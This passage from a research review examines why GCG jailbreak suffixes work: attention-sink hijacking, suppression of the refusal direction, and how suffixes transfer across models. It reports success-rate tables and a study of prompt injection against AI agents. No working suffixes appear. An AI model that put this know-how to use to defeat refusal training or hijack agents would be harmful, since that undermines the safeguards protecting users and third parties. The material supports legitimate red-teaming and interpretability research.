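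Attention sinks arise partly because a head's weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. The head can then attend to a token with a small value vector, which changes the output very little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced this in controlled experiments. The smaller the change that attention was supposed to make at certain tokens, the more the trained model relied on a low-value sink. Other sinks broadcast their content to many positions. In one layer that the study examined, their value vectors were about as long as those of other tokens. The two kinds of sink can look the same in a plot of attention weights.

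*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 20% success rate would rise to about 75% or fall to about 3%. They are also the largest effects found, and typical ones may be much smaller. Still, success changed in both directions across several models and suffix-based attacks, which extends the evidence beyond GCG on Gemma2-2B.

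The study traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens change the residual stream along that direction, and these changes build up across layers until they suppress the refusal signal. The suffix would then lower the refusal signal at the template tokens by capturing attention there.

### Displacing the request or overwriting it

A suffix that captures attention could lower the refusal signal in two ways. It could *displace* the request, so that less information about harm reaches the template tokens, or it could *overwrite* the signal by adding content that points away from refusal.

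Suppose an attention head gives the request a weight of 0.5, and the request's value vector has a refusal component of 10. The head then contributes 5 to the refusal signal. Adding a suffix that takes 60% of the head's attention lowers the request's weight to 0.2. If the suffix has no refusal component, the head's contribution falls to 2. If the suffix has a refusal component of −5, the contribution is 0.2 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the head now reduces the refusal signal.

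Neither knockout nor the dominance score can show whether the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding something of its own. Blocking the suffix removes anything it was adding, but it also returns attention to the request, because the remaining weights must still sum to one. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the magnitude of the suffix's contribution and not its content, and their analysis centres on GCG. A direct test would keep the attention weights of a successful attack but set the suffix's value vectors to zero. If the model still complied, drawing attention away from the request would be enough for the attack to work.

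Srivastava and Panda's experiments give some indirect evidence for overwriting. They switched off up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt, where developers put safety instructions. If refusal depended on what these heads pass on, this should have weakened it, but each of three models lost at most one of its 39 to 50 refusals. When they instead optimised five tokens to draw attention away from the system prompt in the layers richest in such heads, Mistral-7B answered 36% of 200 harmful requests and Llama-3-8B answered 30%. They conclude that a model can compensate for a missing head but not for a misdirected one, which passes on a corrupted signal.

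That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The researchers chose the 20 heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, by where their attention goes, without checking that they affect refusal. The added tokens also affected other heads in the same layers. The researchers used a keyword list to decide what counted as an answer, which tends to overstate success. On Gemma-2-9B, the attack cut attention to the system prompt by 46% on average in the three targeted layers but worked on only 1% of requests. Losing attention was not enough there, perhaps because this model's attention to the system prompt is less concentrated. No layer accounts for more than 18% of the total across the model's 20 leading heads, compared with 52% for the first layer of Llama-3-8B.

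*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares a model's internal state with and without a GCG suffix, using a dictionary of directions that stand for named concepts. It measures the state at the last template token, before the model has written anything. Across models, suffixes moved this state towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a preference model. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

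Some of these shifts may only reflect the outcome, since a model that is about to comply should be closer to "generating harmful content". The cipher result is more specific and would make sense if the model treated the suffix as encoded text. But the comparison was with the plain request, so a random string might cause the same shift without causing a jailbreak. Repeating the measurement with random suffixes would test whether the shift is a reaction to the attack or to any gibberish.

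### Where the account runs out

When Eddoubi and colleagues placed the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it, attention at most layers stayed on the request, yet the jailbreak still worked. GCG can evidently find inputs that suppress refusal without drawing attention away from the request, at least when attention is averaged over each layer, which could hide a few heads that behave differently. The hijacking account is therefore best supported for tokens that come directly before the template, and even there only for a small number of models.

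For those suffixes, the attention account shows where in the model the attack acts better than the refusal direction does, because it identifies the route by which the suffix takes effect, while the refusal direction is only a signal that changes at the end of that route. It explains much less about why such suffixes exist. A suffix token receives so much attention because its key vector matches the query of a template token unusually well. Random tokens mostly lack such keys, and researchers do not know why training gave them to the particular combinations that GCG finds.

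Attention sinks offer a partial answer. A model that has learned to send spare attention to certain tokens has queries that some keys can match strongly, whatever the prompt is about. A suffix whose tokens have similar keys would draw attention away from almost any request, which would also help explain why one suffix can work on many requests. This is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by comparing the keys of suffix tokens with those of ordinary sinks, or by training models with an attention mechanism that does not need sinks and checking whether GCG succeeds less often against them.

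The attention a suffix attracts may result from earlier processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* found that, in four small text classifiers related to BERT, the adversarial signal first forms in early MLP layers at the suffix's positions and then spreads to other positions through attention.

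## Why suffixes transfer to some requests and models and not others

An attacker without access to a model's weights needs a suffix optimised on another model that still works on the target. Researchers disagreed for about two years over how common such suffixes are, largely because they counted them differently.

### The first results

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested 388 harmful requests on five commercial models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

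| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
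| At least one of these attempts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The best-known figures come from the last row, which uses the most generous count. The attacker gets four attempts per request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together. PaLM-2 also produced eight answers per attempt, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

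Longer optimisation did not always improve transfer. During the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, transfer to the commercial models improved over the first half of the 500 steps, then declined while the attack loss kept falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which late token swaps fit the suffix to details of the source models that other models do not share.

They also suggested that the success rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs.

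### A typical suffix and the best of fifty

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used the same combinations of source models, optimised three suffixes on each, and reported the average increase in success over the plain requests. They replaced the keyword list with Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content. They also chose a more varied set of AdvBench requests, because 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb".

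The average increase in attack success rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 13B version in either direction. Even suffixes optimised on the 13B version raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Each search could run for 24 hours, so overfitting may have weakened transfer in some cases.

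Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and state that their results do not contradict the original ones. They argue that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that work on most other models, but they do not claim that none exist.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, looked for the exceptional suffixes that work on many requests. For each of five open models, they made one suffix for each of 50 requests, then tested every suffix on all 50. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of suffixes on their own requests and of the best suffix on all 50.

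| Source model | Own request, source model | Best of 50, source model | Best of 50, Vicuna | Best of 50, Llama-2 | Best of 50, GPT-3.5 | Best of 50, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34 | 88 | 80 | 88 | 50 | 2 |
| Llama-3 | 2 | 18 | 94 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 22 | 82 | 100 | 4 | 92 | 0 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 20 | 92 | 92 | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 54 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

The 88% for Llama-2 replaces the 92% in the workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*.

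An attack's reported success rate can differ greatly depending on whether researchers average over three suffixes or report the best of 50. Suppose one suffix in ten works on 80% of requests and the rest work on 5%. The average success rate is then 12.5%. A researcher who makes three suffixes has a 73% chance of finding none that work broadly, while one who makes 50 is almost certain to find at least one. Huang and colleagues put the actual share of broadly effective suffixes below 10%.

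Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix separately for each target, which takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 prompts to that target, a number the table does not show. The transfer columns therefore apply to an attacker who can test suffixes on the target first. Meade and colleagues' averages are closer to what an attacker should expect from an untested suffix.

Some of the disagreement comes from how success is counted, but that doesn't explain the failures on certain models. No suffix from another model worked on more than 4% of requests to Llama-2, or more than 2% of requests to Llama-3 or GPT-4. Picking the best of 50 suffixes barely helps on these models.

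The experiment also found that suffixes did better, on average, across all 50 requests than on the ones they were made for. Restarting GCG with different random seeds changed how many requests a suffix worked on by a lot, which helps to explain why the best of the 50 suffixes did so well. This variation also makes luck a more plausible explanation for the original GCG results on Llama-2, where a shared suffix beat the tailored ones. But luck should affect a suffix's own request and other requests equally, so it can't explain why the average suffix did worse on its own request. Huang and colleagues suggest that the search gets stuck in a poor solution for the request it is optimising for. If so, the loss is a poor measure of success on that request in particular, perhaps because the search fits the exact words of its target prefix.

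### Which models resist

Meade and colleagues trace resistance to the method of safety training. The models that resisted had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation), while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate example answers.

In an experiment that supports this quite directly, they trained the Llama-2-7B base model to imitate answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On plain requests from five safety benchmarks, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the original was much harder to attack. Models can evidently give the same answers to ordinary prompts and still respond very differently to a suffix.

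Preference optimisation doesn't guarantee resistance, however. GPT-3.5 had this kind of training, and suffixes transfer to it easily. Qwen2.5-3B had it too, but was the most vulnerable of four models in a later study, including Vicuna, which was trained only to imitate examples. The amount of safety-related preference training may matter more than the method, though none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the amount.

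Transfer also works much better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than in the other direction. The best Llama-3 suffix worked on 94% of requests to Vicuna, but the best Vicuna suffix worked on only 2% of requests to Llama-3. Vicuna was vulnerable to the best suffix from every source. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect the target's weakness more than any similarity between the two models.

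Huang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that GPT-3.5 is vulnerable because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, imitates it. The best suffix optimised on Vicuna worked on 54% of requests to GPT-3.5, about the same as the best suffixes from Llama-2 and Llama-3, while the best from Mistral v0.1 worked on 92%.

### Newer models

Nonsense suffixes transfer poorly to the commercial models that followed GPT-4. Huang and colleagues tried all 50 of their Llama-3 suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. By this generous count, plain GCG reached 70% on GPT-3.5, but 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on the reasoning model o3-mini. Readable role-play prompts from Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN reached 96%, 70% and 38% on the same three models. Success fell much more sharply on the newer models for the nonsense suffixes than for the role-play prompts.

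*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested later models, but on prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. The attack succeeds if an AI agent carries out an instruction planted in an email or document, such as a request to send a message. Software checks whether the agent took the action, so the results do not depend on a judge model. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it.

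Hofer and colleagues tested transfer on 20 combinations of user task and attacker's instruction, using strings that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in per cent for strings optimised on one combination and for strings optimised on many.

| Target model | Optimised on one combination | Optimised on many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
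| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect on a Qwen model nearly 60 times larger but lost almost all of it on most models from other developers. The readable instruction may explain part of the success within the Qwen family, since on its own it worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in one of the four task areas and 20% in another.

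Poor transfer does not fully explain the failure on GPT-5, because TAP, the black-box tree search, attacked GPT-5 directly and still succeeded in under 5% of attempts. On Qwen3-4B, when each method optimised one attack for many tasks, TAP had a success rate of 45.2% and GCG 24.1%. GCG did no better in this setting than a version that chose its replacement tokens at random, so its gradients seem to have helped little.

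Prompt injection results do not carry over directly to jailbreaks. An injected string has to make the model treat text in a document as an instruction. It need not weaken refusal, because models have not learned to refuse requests to send an email. The experiment gives good evidence that optimised strings are often specific to a model family, but it can't show whether a suffix that suppresses refusal in one family would do so in another.

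### Three measurements of a suffix's effect

The largest attempt to explain transfer starts from the refusal direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Sarah Ball, Niki Hasrati and colleagues used GCG to attack Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. They ran it 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tested each suffix on the other 99 requests. A judge model assessed the responses, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65%.

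Let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the residual stream at the end of request $i$, $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ the same with suffix $j$ added, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the refusal direction with length 1. Up to a constant scale, the three measurements are

$$c_i = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{a}_i - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \big\| (\mathbf{a}_{ij} - \mathbf{a}_i) + \Delta_{ij}\hat{\mathbf{r}} \big\|$$

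*Refusal connectivity*, $c_i$, is the strength of the refusal signal before the attack. *Suffix push*, $\Delta_{ij}$, is how far the suffix lowers that signal. *Orthogonal shift*, $\delta_{ij}$, is the size of the change the suffix makes at right angles to the refusal direction.

The earlier two-dimensional example had $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.8, 0.6) and a harmful request at (5, 5), so its refusal connectivity is 7. Suppose a suffix moves the request to (2, −1), where the refusal signal is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The suffix push is 7 − 1 = 6. The movement is (−3, −6), and subtracting the part along the refusal direction, (−4.8, −3.6), leaves (1.8, −2.4). The orthogonal shift is the length of this remainder, 3.

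The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability $P$ that suffix $j$ jailbreaks request $i$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij} + \beta_3 \delta_{ij} + \text{products of pairs} + u_i + v_j$$

The term $u_i$ accounts for some requests being easier than others for unknown reasons, and $v_j$ does the same for suffixes. Each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. In the table, the first variance column includes only the three measurements and their products, and the second also includes $u_i$ and $v_j$.

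| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variance explained by measurements | Variance explained in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

On Qwen, a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of working on a typical request when all three measurements are average. Raising the push by one standard deviation increases that chance to about 39%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same change increases it from 0.14% to 0.4%. The three measurements explain much less for Llama, where most of what the full regression explains comes from differences between requests and between suffixes that the measurements don't capture.

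The subject of a request has little effect on whether a suffix transfers to it. The researchers tested whether a suffix made for one request works better on others with a similar meaning. They measured similarity using both the model's activations and a separate model that compares sentences. Similarity explained at most 5% of the variance in transfer, and almost none on Vicuna. A suffix made for a request about fraud is therefore only slightly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on an unrelated one. Meade and colleagues likewise found that suffixes for models without preference training worked on hate speech and other subjects not used in the search.

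The regression also worked for suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B and tested on Qwen. The measurements explained 35% of the variance, and push again had a clear effect. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama-3.2-1B for the regression to show any significant effect.

### A measurement taken after the fact

Suffix push was the best predictor on three of the four models, but measuring it requires running the suffix on the request in the target model and reading the activations. The same run also gives the first-token probabilities, which provide a simpler estimate of success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues did not test whether push predicts success better than this estimate.

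The measurements are also less independent than they look. Subtracting suffix push from refusal connectivity gives the refusal signal that remains with the suffix in place. If a model refused whenever this remaining signal was high enough, connectivity would have a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as in the table. The main result may therefore show little more than that models comply when their refusal signal is low.

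Of the three measurements, only refusal connectivity can be measured before the attack, and on its own it predicted transfer clearly only on Vicuna. A better test of prediction would be to measure each suffix's average push on ten requests and use it to forecast success on the other 90. If that forecast were more accurate than one based on how many of the ten requests the suffix jailbroke, push would add information beyond the success count.

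Experiments that change these quantities give better evidence of cause, but the effects were small. The researchers had a model rephrase each request ten times. Versions with a weaker refusal signal were easier to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2-1B. Wording can matter much more than this suggests. A member of Zou and colleagues' team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work with the suffixes. But that person was trying to make each attack succeed, and may have changed something other than the refusal signal.

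Adding a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss raised the average success of suffixes on Llama-3.2-1B from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Each gain is the best from six settings, so chance probably inflates it. Stronger rewards made the suffixes worse than ordinary GCG's.

Huang and colleagues got much larger gains by penalising the refusal signal on Llama-3. The share of requests on which suffixes worked, among those they were made for, rose from 2% to 50%. With a further change to the target text, the best suffix's transfer rose from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5 and from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o. Cakar and colleagues had little success with a similar penalty on Llama-2, but they had dropped the target prefix, while Huang and colleagues kept a target answer in the loss. Lowering the refusal signal may help a suffix only if the search also makes a compliant answer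 likely, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

Push does not explain why one suffix lowers the signal on many requests and another on few. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* links universality to attention, which suggests that suffixes that work on more requests capture more of the template tokens' attention. Researchers could combine the two explanations by checking whether suffixes with higher dominance also push further, and whether dominance still predicts success among suffixes with equal push.

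### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

None of these measurements compares one model with another, but *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 33 strategies, and scored ten answers to each prompt. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the source model.

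To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlap. If one model's three nearest prompts are A, B and C, and the other's are B, C and D, the lists share two of the four distinct prompts, so the overlap is 0.5. This measure works even when the two models' vectors have different lengths, and it does not depend on how either model represents harmful requests.

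When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For dissimilar models, the results varied, and some pairs still shared many jailbreaks. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for predictable transfer.

Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar. They trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in the source model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source model transferred better to the target after this training, and so did new GCG suffixes optimised on the trained source model. Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar test of their explanation for GPT-3.5's vulnerability. Imitation can evidently improve transfer, although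 Vicuna gained little from it.

The experiment shows that imitation improves transfer, but not that more similar representations are the reason. Training the source model on the target's answers also teaches it the target's style, so suffixes may then be optimised to produce openings that the target is likely to use. Transfer also did not closely follow the similarity measure during training. A useful control would be to train the source model on a third model's answers. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, similarity to that target would not be the cause.

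Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. But such gaps alone could also explain the evidence, because models with similar representations often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training, which could leave the same gaps.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models share representations of refusal. Its experiments map one model's refusal direction into another model and remove it there. In three pairs of models, this made the second model easier to jailbreak than removing a random direction did, whichever model the refusal direction came from. One pair was Mistral and Mamba, which is built without attention. Removing Mamba's mapped direction from Mistral gave a jailbreak success rate of 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction.

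If two models represent refusal in corresponding ways, a suffix that lowers the refusal signal in one model has a matching signal to act on in the other. But the suffix acts on that signal through the second model's own token embeddings and layers, which may respond to the same string quite differently. That could be why Hofer and colleagues' suffixes transferred between Qwen models of very different sizes but mostly failed on models from other developers.

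## How models process text that humans cannot read

Most suffixes fail on models they weren't optimised on, perhaps because they have no meaning and only exploit quirks of the original model. They could also carry a compressed meaning that models have learned and people can't see. If so, they should have the same effect on other models trained on similar text, and replacing a word with a related one should not change that effect. A suffix that only exploits quirks should work on one model and stop working after small changes. Researchers have mostly studied this question with harmless prompts, which keeps it separate from refusal.

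### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for nonsense that has the same effect as an ordinary prompt. They gave a model a readable prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 answers $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and used GCG to find the prompt that makes those answers most likely:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

This is a maximum-likelihood problem in which the unknown is a piece of text. Solving it also minimises an estimate of the KL divergence between the two prompts' answers,

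$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

because the first term does not depend on $p$. Suppose the original prompt produces answers A and B with a probability of 0.5 each. A candidate that gives each of them 0.4 has a divergence of 0.22. A candidate that gives A 0.9 and B 0.05 has a divergence of 0.86, although it makes one of the right answers almost certain. An evil twin therefore has to reproduce the whole range of answers, whereas a jailbreak suffix only has to make one opening likely.

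For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a twin that was a jumble of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same 100 answers, guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. A typical answer was about 80 times less likely under the twin than under the original prompt, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's question. This comparison favours the twin, because the search optimised this measure. Starting an answer with slightly different words can also make it far less probable without changing its meaning.

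The results depended heavily on where the search started. Twins that started as GPT-4's guess beat that guess on 92% of prompts, while those that started as arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4's guesses. Words such as "stars" may therefore be left over from a readable question that the search started with.

Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins of this second kind, optimised on Vicuna, and tested them on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B received the top rating on 71 twins. Most of the other models did nearly as well or better, with 75 for Gemini Pro, 64 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 62 for GPT-4, but Claude 3 Haiku received the top rating on only 36.

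### What individual tokens contribute

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such strings token by token. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat training, continue passages from Wikipedia. Using a variant of GCG, they found 208 ten-token strings, each of which made the model produce one of these continuations exactly. To see what each token did, they deleted tokens, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position.

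The table shows the approximate make-up of a typical string, calculated from the published averages. A token counts as filler if more than 50 other tokens can replace it without changing the continuation.

| Role | Effect of changing the token | Number out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Almost any replacement ruins the continuation | 1 |
| Key tokens | Few substitutes work, often ones with a related meaning | 4 |
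| Fillers | Many unrelated substitutes work, but deletion does not | 3 |
| Prunable tokens | Deletion changes nothing | 2 |

Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all tokens had no effect. The search probably included them only because it had to fill ten positions. Among the key tokens, "Irish" could replace "Ireland" and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The last token usually formed a common word pair with the first word of the continuation, but most neighbouring pairs inside the string never occurred in the training data.

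Some replacements changed the continuation in a predictable way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of Arizona. The effect was small among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

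Token order matters in these strings, since shuffling the tokens before the last one nearly always destroyed the continuation. Melamed and colleagues found that the importance of order depends on the model. On Pythia models, shuffling changed the effect of readable prompts more than that of their unreadable twins, while on Mistral it usually changed the effect of the twins more. They also replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, which disrupted the twins more than the readable prompts. This is compatible with the existence of fillers, because a filler with hundreds of possible substitutes can still fail when replaced with one particular odd token.

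Ordinary text had a similar structure. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. The passages were about four times as long as the strings, so they had more tokens that could be removed. Still, the model appears to rely on a few words and the end of the prompt in both cases.

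### Forcing a chosen sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20 tokens that make a chat model write a specific sentence. They took 200 target sentences from each of four sources and counted a success only if the output contained the exact target. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Harmful strings (AdvBench) |
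|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

On Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded on 91% of targets of up to ten tokens, but on fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. Predictable targets also seem to be easier, since the sources with the lowest average perplexity had the highest success rates, although this pattern was not clear for individual sentences. The search succeeded on under 3% of targets made of random tokens, though newer search algorithms do far better on them.

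Safety training evidently did not make it harder to force models to produce the harmful sentences. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not extend to inputs this unlike ordinary text. But a language model wrote most of the AdvBench strings, which makes them unusually predictable. Comparing harmful and harmless targets of equal length and perplexity would show whether safety training adds any resistance.

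Some tokens in the strings are related to the target text. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the targets. On average, about two of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in its target. However, strings that shared more tokens with the target were not significantly more likely to work.

The strings are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the working strings, and removing all punctuation broke 97%. Part of this fragility comes from the strict definition of success, since a string fails if the model changes even one word of the target.

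### Internal processing

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested whether gibberish and readable prompts activate similar parts of a model, as one might expect if gibberish worked by conveying the same meaning. It used two small OPT models and factual tasks, such as naming the continent a place belongs to. The larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with prompts found by AutoPrompt and 28.8% of the time with prompts written by people.

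Human prompts and AutoPrompt's prompts activated largely different MLP units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind and at most 26 for prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of AutoPrompt's often responded to code, symbols and word fragments. The evidence about what AutoPrompt's units respond to is weak because only four units per model met the selection criteria.

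Kervadec and colleagues doubt that each prompt exploits a separate accident, because some of the units were active across many tasks. They suggest that training creates a general route for unnatural input as a side effect. When they ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of the larger model, almost none of the resulting prompts gave a single right answer, so the effect depends on training. But they say they can't explain how units that respond to punctuation help the model name a continent. Low overlap is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because readable prompts in English and French, or in prose and code, might differ just as much.

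*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) extended the work to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell twins from their originals using only a few features of the model's activations. But setting those features to zero disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so the models do not seem to rely on them more for gibberish than for ordinary text.

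In the chat-trained models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The final convergence is expected, because the search selected twins that gave the same output. The divergence in the middle suggests that the model can reach similar answers through different computations.

The twins also contained more tokens that are rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that the model has had too little training on these tokens, which could give them unusually strong effects. If so, the effects would come from insufficient training rather than from what the tokens mean.

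### Noisy text that models can still use

The most direct case for meaning comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a readable text $S$, inserted exclamation marks, and used a search similar to GCG to find a string $x$ from which several models could reconstruct the original:

$$\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

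Here $M$ runs over the models and $t$ over instructions such as a request to translate the string into ordinary language. The researchers then asked the models readable questions about the text. One set was about invented entities, so that the models could not answer from memory, and another was made up of simple mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five models that the search had not used.

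| Version of the text | Invented entities | Simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with inserted symbols | 54 | 27 |
| After the search | 80 | 54 |

The search added information that other models could use. GPT-4o's accuracy on invented entities, for example, rose from 61% to 88%. But the strings still contain many words from the original, and Duan and colleagues report much worse results when they excluded those words. Their analysis suggests that models pick out the familiar words and infer how they fit together. So the search may have mostly restored words and put them in a more helpful order. Giving people the same strings would test whether the strings contain anything that only models can use.

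In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as these strings, each paired with its normal answer. These models won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on the readable versions. On a separate collection of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after this training, compared with 0.760 for readable instructions and 0.631 for empty ones. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 with both the unreadable and readable instructions and 0.582 with empty ones, so most of its improvement came from the answers alone.

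### Why the search returns gibberish

Even if a readable prompt would work equally well, GCG has no reason to find it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that nonsense appears because the usual loss ignores how probable the prompt itself is. For a question $q$ and a target answer $a$, they replace it with

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

which is lowest for the question that is most probable given the answer, by Bayes' rule. Instead of minimising this loss, they sample questions in proportion to their probability. The sampler starts from a plausible question, proposes small edits, and accepts each with a probability that depends on how it changes the loss.

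In tests on 371 questions with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method produced mostly readable questions, but they made the answer slightly less likely than the original questions did. Plain GCG produced gibberish that made the answer more likely than the originals did.

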